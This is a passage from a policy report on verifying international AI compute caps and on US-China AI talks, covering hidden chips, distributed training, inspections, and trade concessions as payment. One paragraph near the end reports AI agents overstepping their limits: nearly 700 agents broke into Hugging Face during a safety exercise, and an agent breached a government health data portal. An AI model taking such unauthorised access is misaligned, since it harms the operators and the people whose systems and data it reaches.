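| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A strict cap is easier to break in secret than a loose one because smaller facilities can break it. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to find facilities with 1,000 chips or fewer, while under a cap of 10²⁶ they could concentrate on much larger ones.

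A cheater could also spread training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose. That cost would not deter a large government, but purchases of that size leave financial records, and finding one site could expose the others. The paper also points to on-site inspections as a proven tool. An arms control treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear sites.

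*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. That seems plausible for large training projects but much less so for rules about use. Once a model exists, an army can run a copy on relatively few chips inside a secure building, and counting chips would not show what orders the model had received. So the limits that countries would most easily accept may be the hardest to verify, except for rules about something public, such as the release of a new model.

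### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has publicly offered money or chips in return for a limit. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and both governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

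In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Less than a week later, the United States introduced its new restrictions on chips and rented computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

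Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. This was a change for him, as he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. Only a day earlier, he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology. He may see no contradiction, since a deal with Xi would not be global regulation. Until there is a text, it is impossible to know whether the guardrails would limit anything either country wants to do.

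Some American politicians want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress adopted that position, American AI companies would want their foreign competitors to face the same rules, as CFC makers did in 1990. The United States would then have a much stronger reason to pay other countries to join.

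Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. China has not asked for payment and might not accept it. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and taking money to hold back its companies would not fit China's chosen role as a provider of AI to poorer countries.

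### Deals without a grant

Supporters of an AI agreement could accept all this and still borrow parts of the ozone bargain, such as a fund that pays only for inspections and for equipment that a limit made worthless. If monitoring added 1% to the four American companies' planned spending for 2026, it would cost about $7 billion, more than the Multilateral Fund has approved in its history. But the companies could pay that themselves, and both governments can afford their own inspectors.

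Grants of this kind would matter more for countries such as Malaysia, which could lose business if an agreement restricted the data centres on their territory. The grants would need a cut-off date like the one in the Fund's HFC rules. Otherwise, investors could buy chips just before the agreement and then claim compensation for them.

Between the United States and China, concessions are more realistic than cash. In September the two governments also agreed on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports. A similar cut of ten percentage points on $30 billion of Chinese goods would save importers and exporters $3 billion a year. That yearly saving is two-thirds of the total the Fund approved in 35 years, and no legislator would have to vote for foreign aid to China. Washington could also restore the tariffs if China broke its promise.

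Tying an AI agreement to trade would expose it to trade disputes. The current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over farm exports could end the truce and any AI limits tied to it.

Sharing safety methods would be easier, and Bessent has said he expects some of it. But better tests would not compensate China for accepting a cap. China may also be suspicious of the exchanges. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials value such talks partly because they reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities.

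A shared fear of accidents may be the best basis for an agreement. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Similar incidents could hit a Chinese hospital or an American power grid without either government intending it. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led even the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate.

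Fear of accidents raises E, the value China places on the safety gain. In the invented example with strong checks, China would accept the cap without payment if it valued that gain at 300 instead of 250. With weak checks, it would have to value the gain at 600. Greater fear therefore reduces the need for payment, but the agreement would still need verification.

It may also support only modest agreements. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Those steps would burden neither government much and would help in a crisis. A severe accident might persuade both governments to go further, but a government that blamed the other for it could just as easily decide it needed more powerful AI to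 defend itself.
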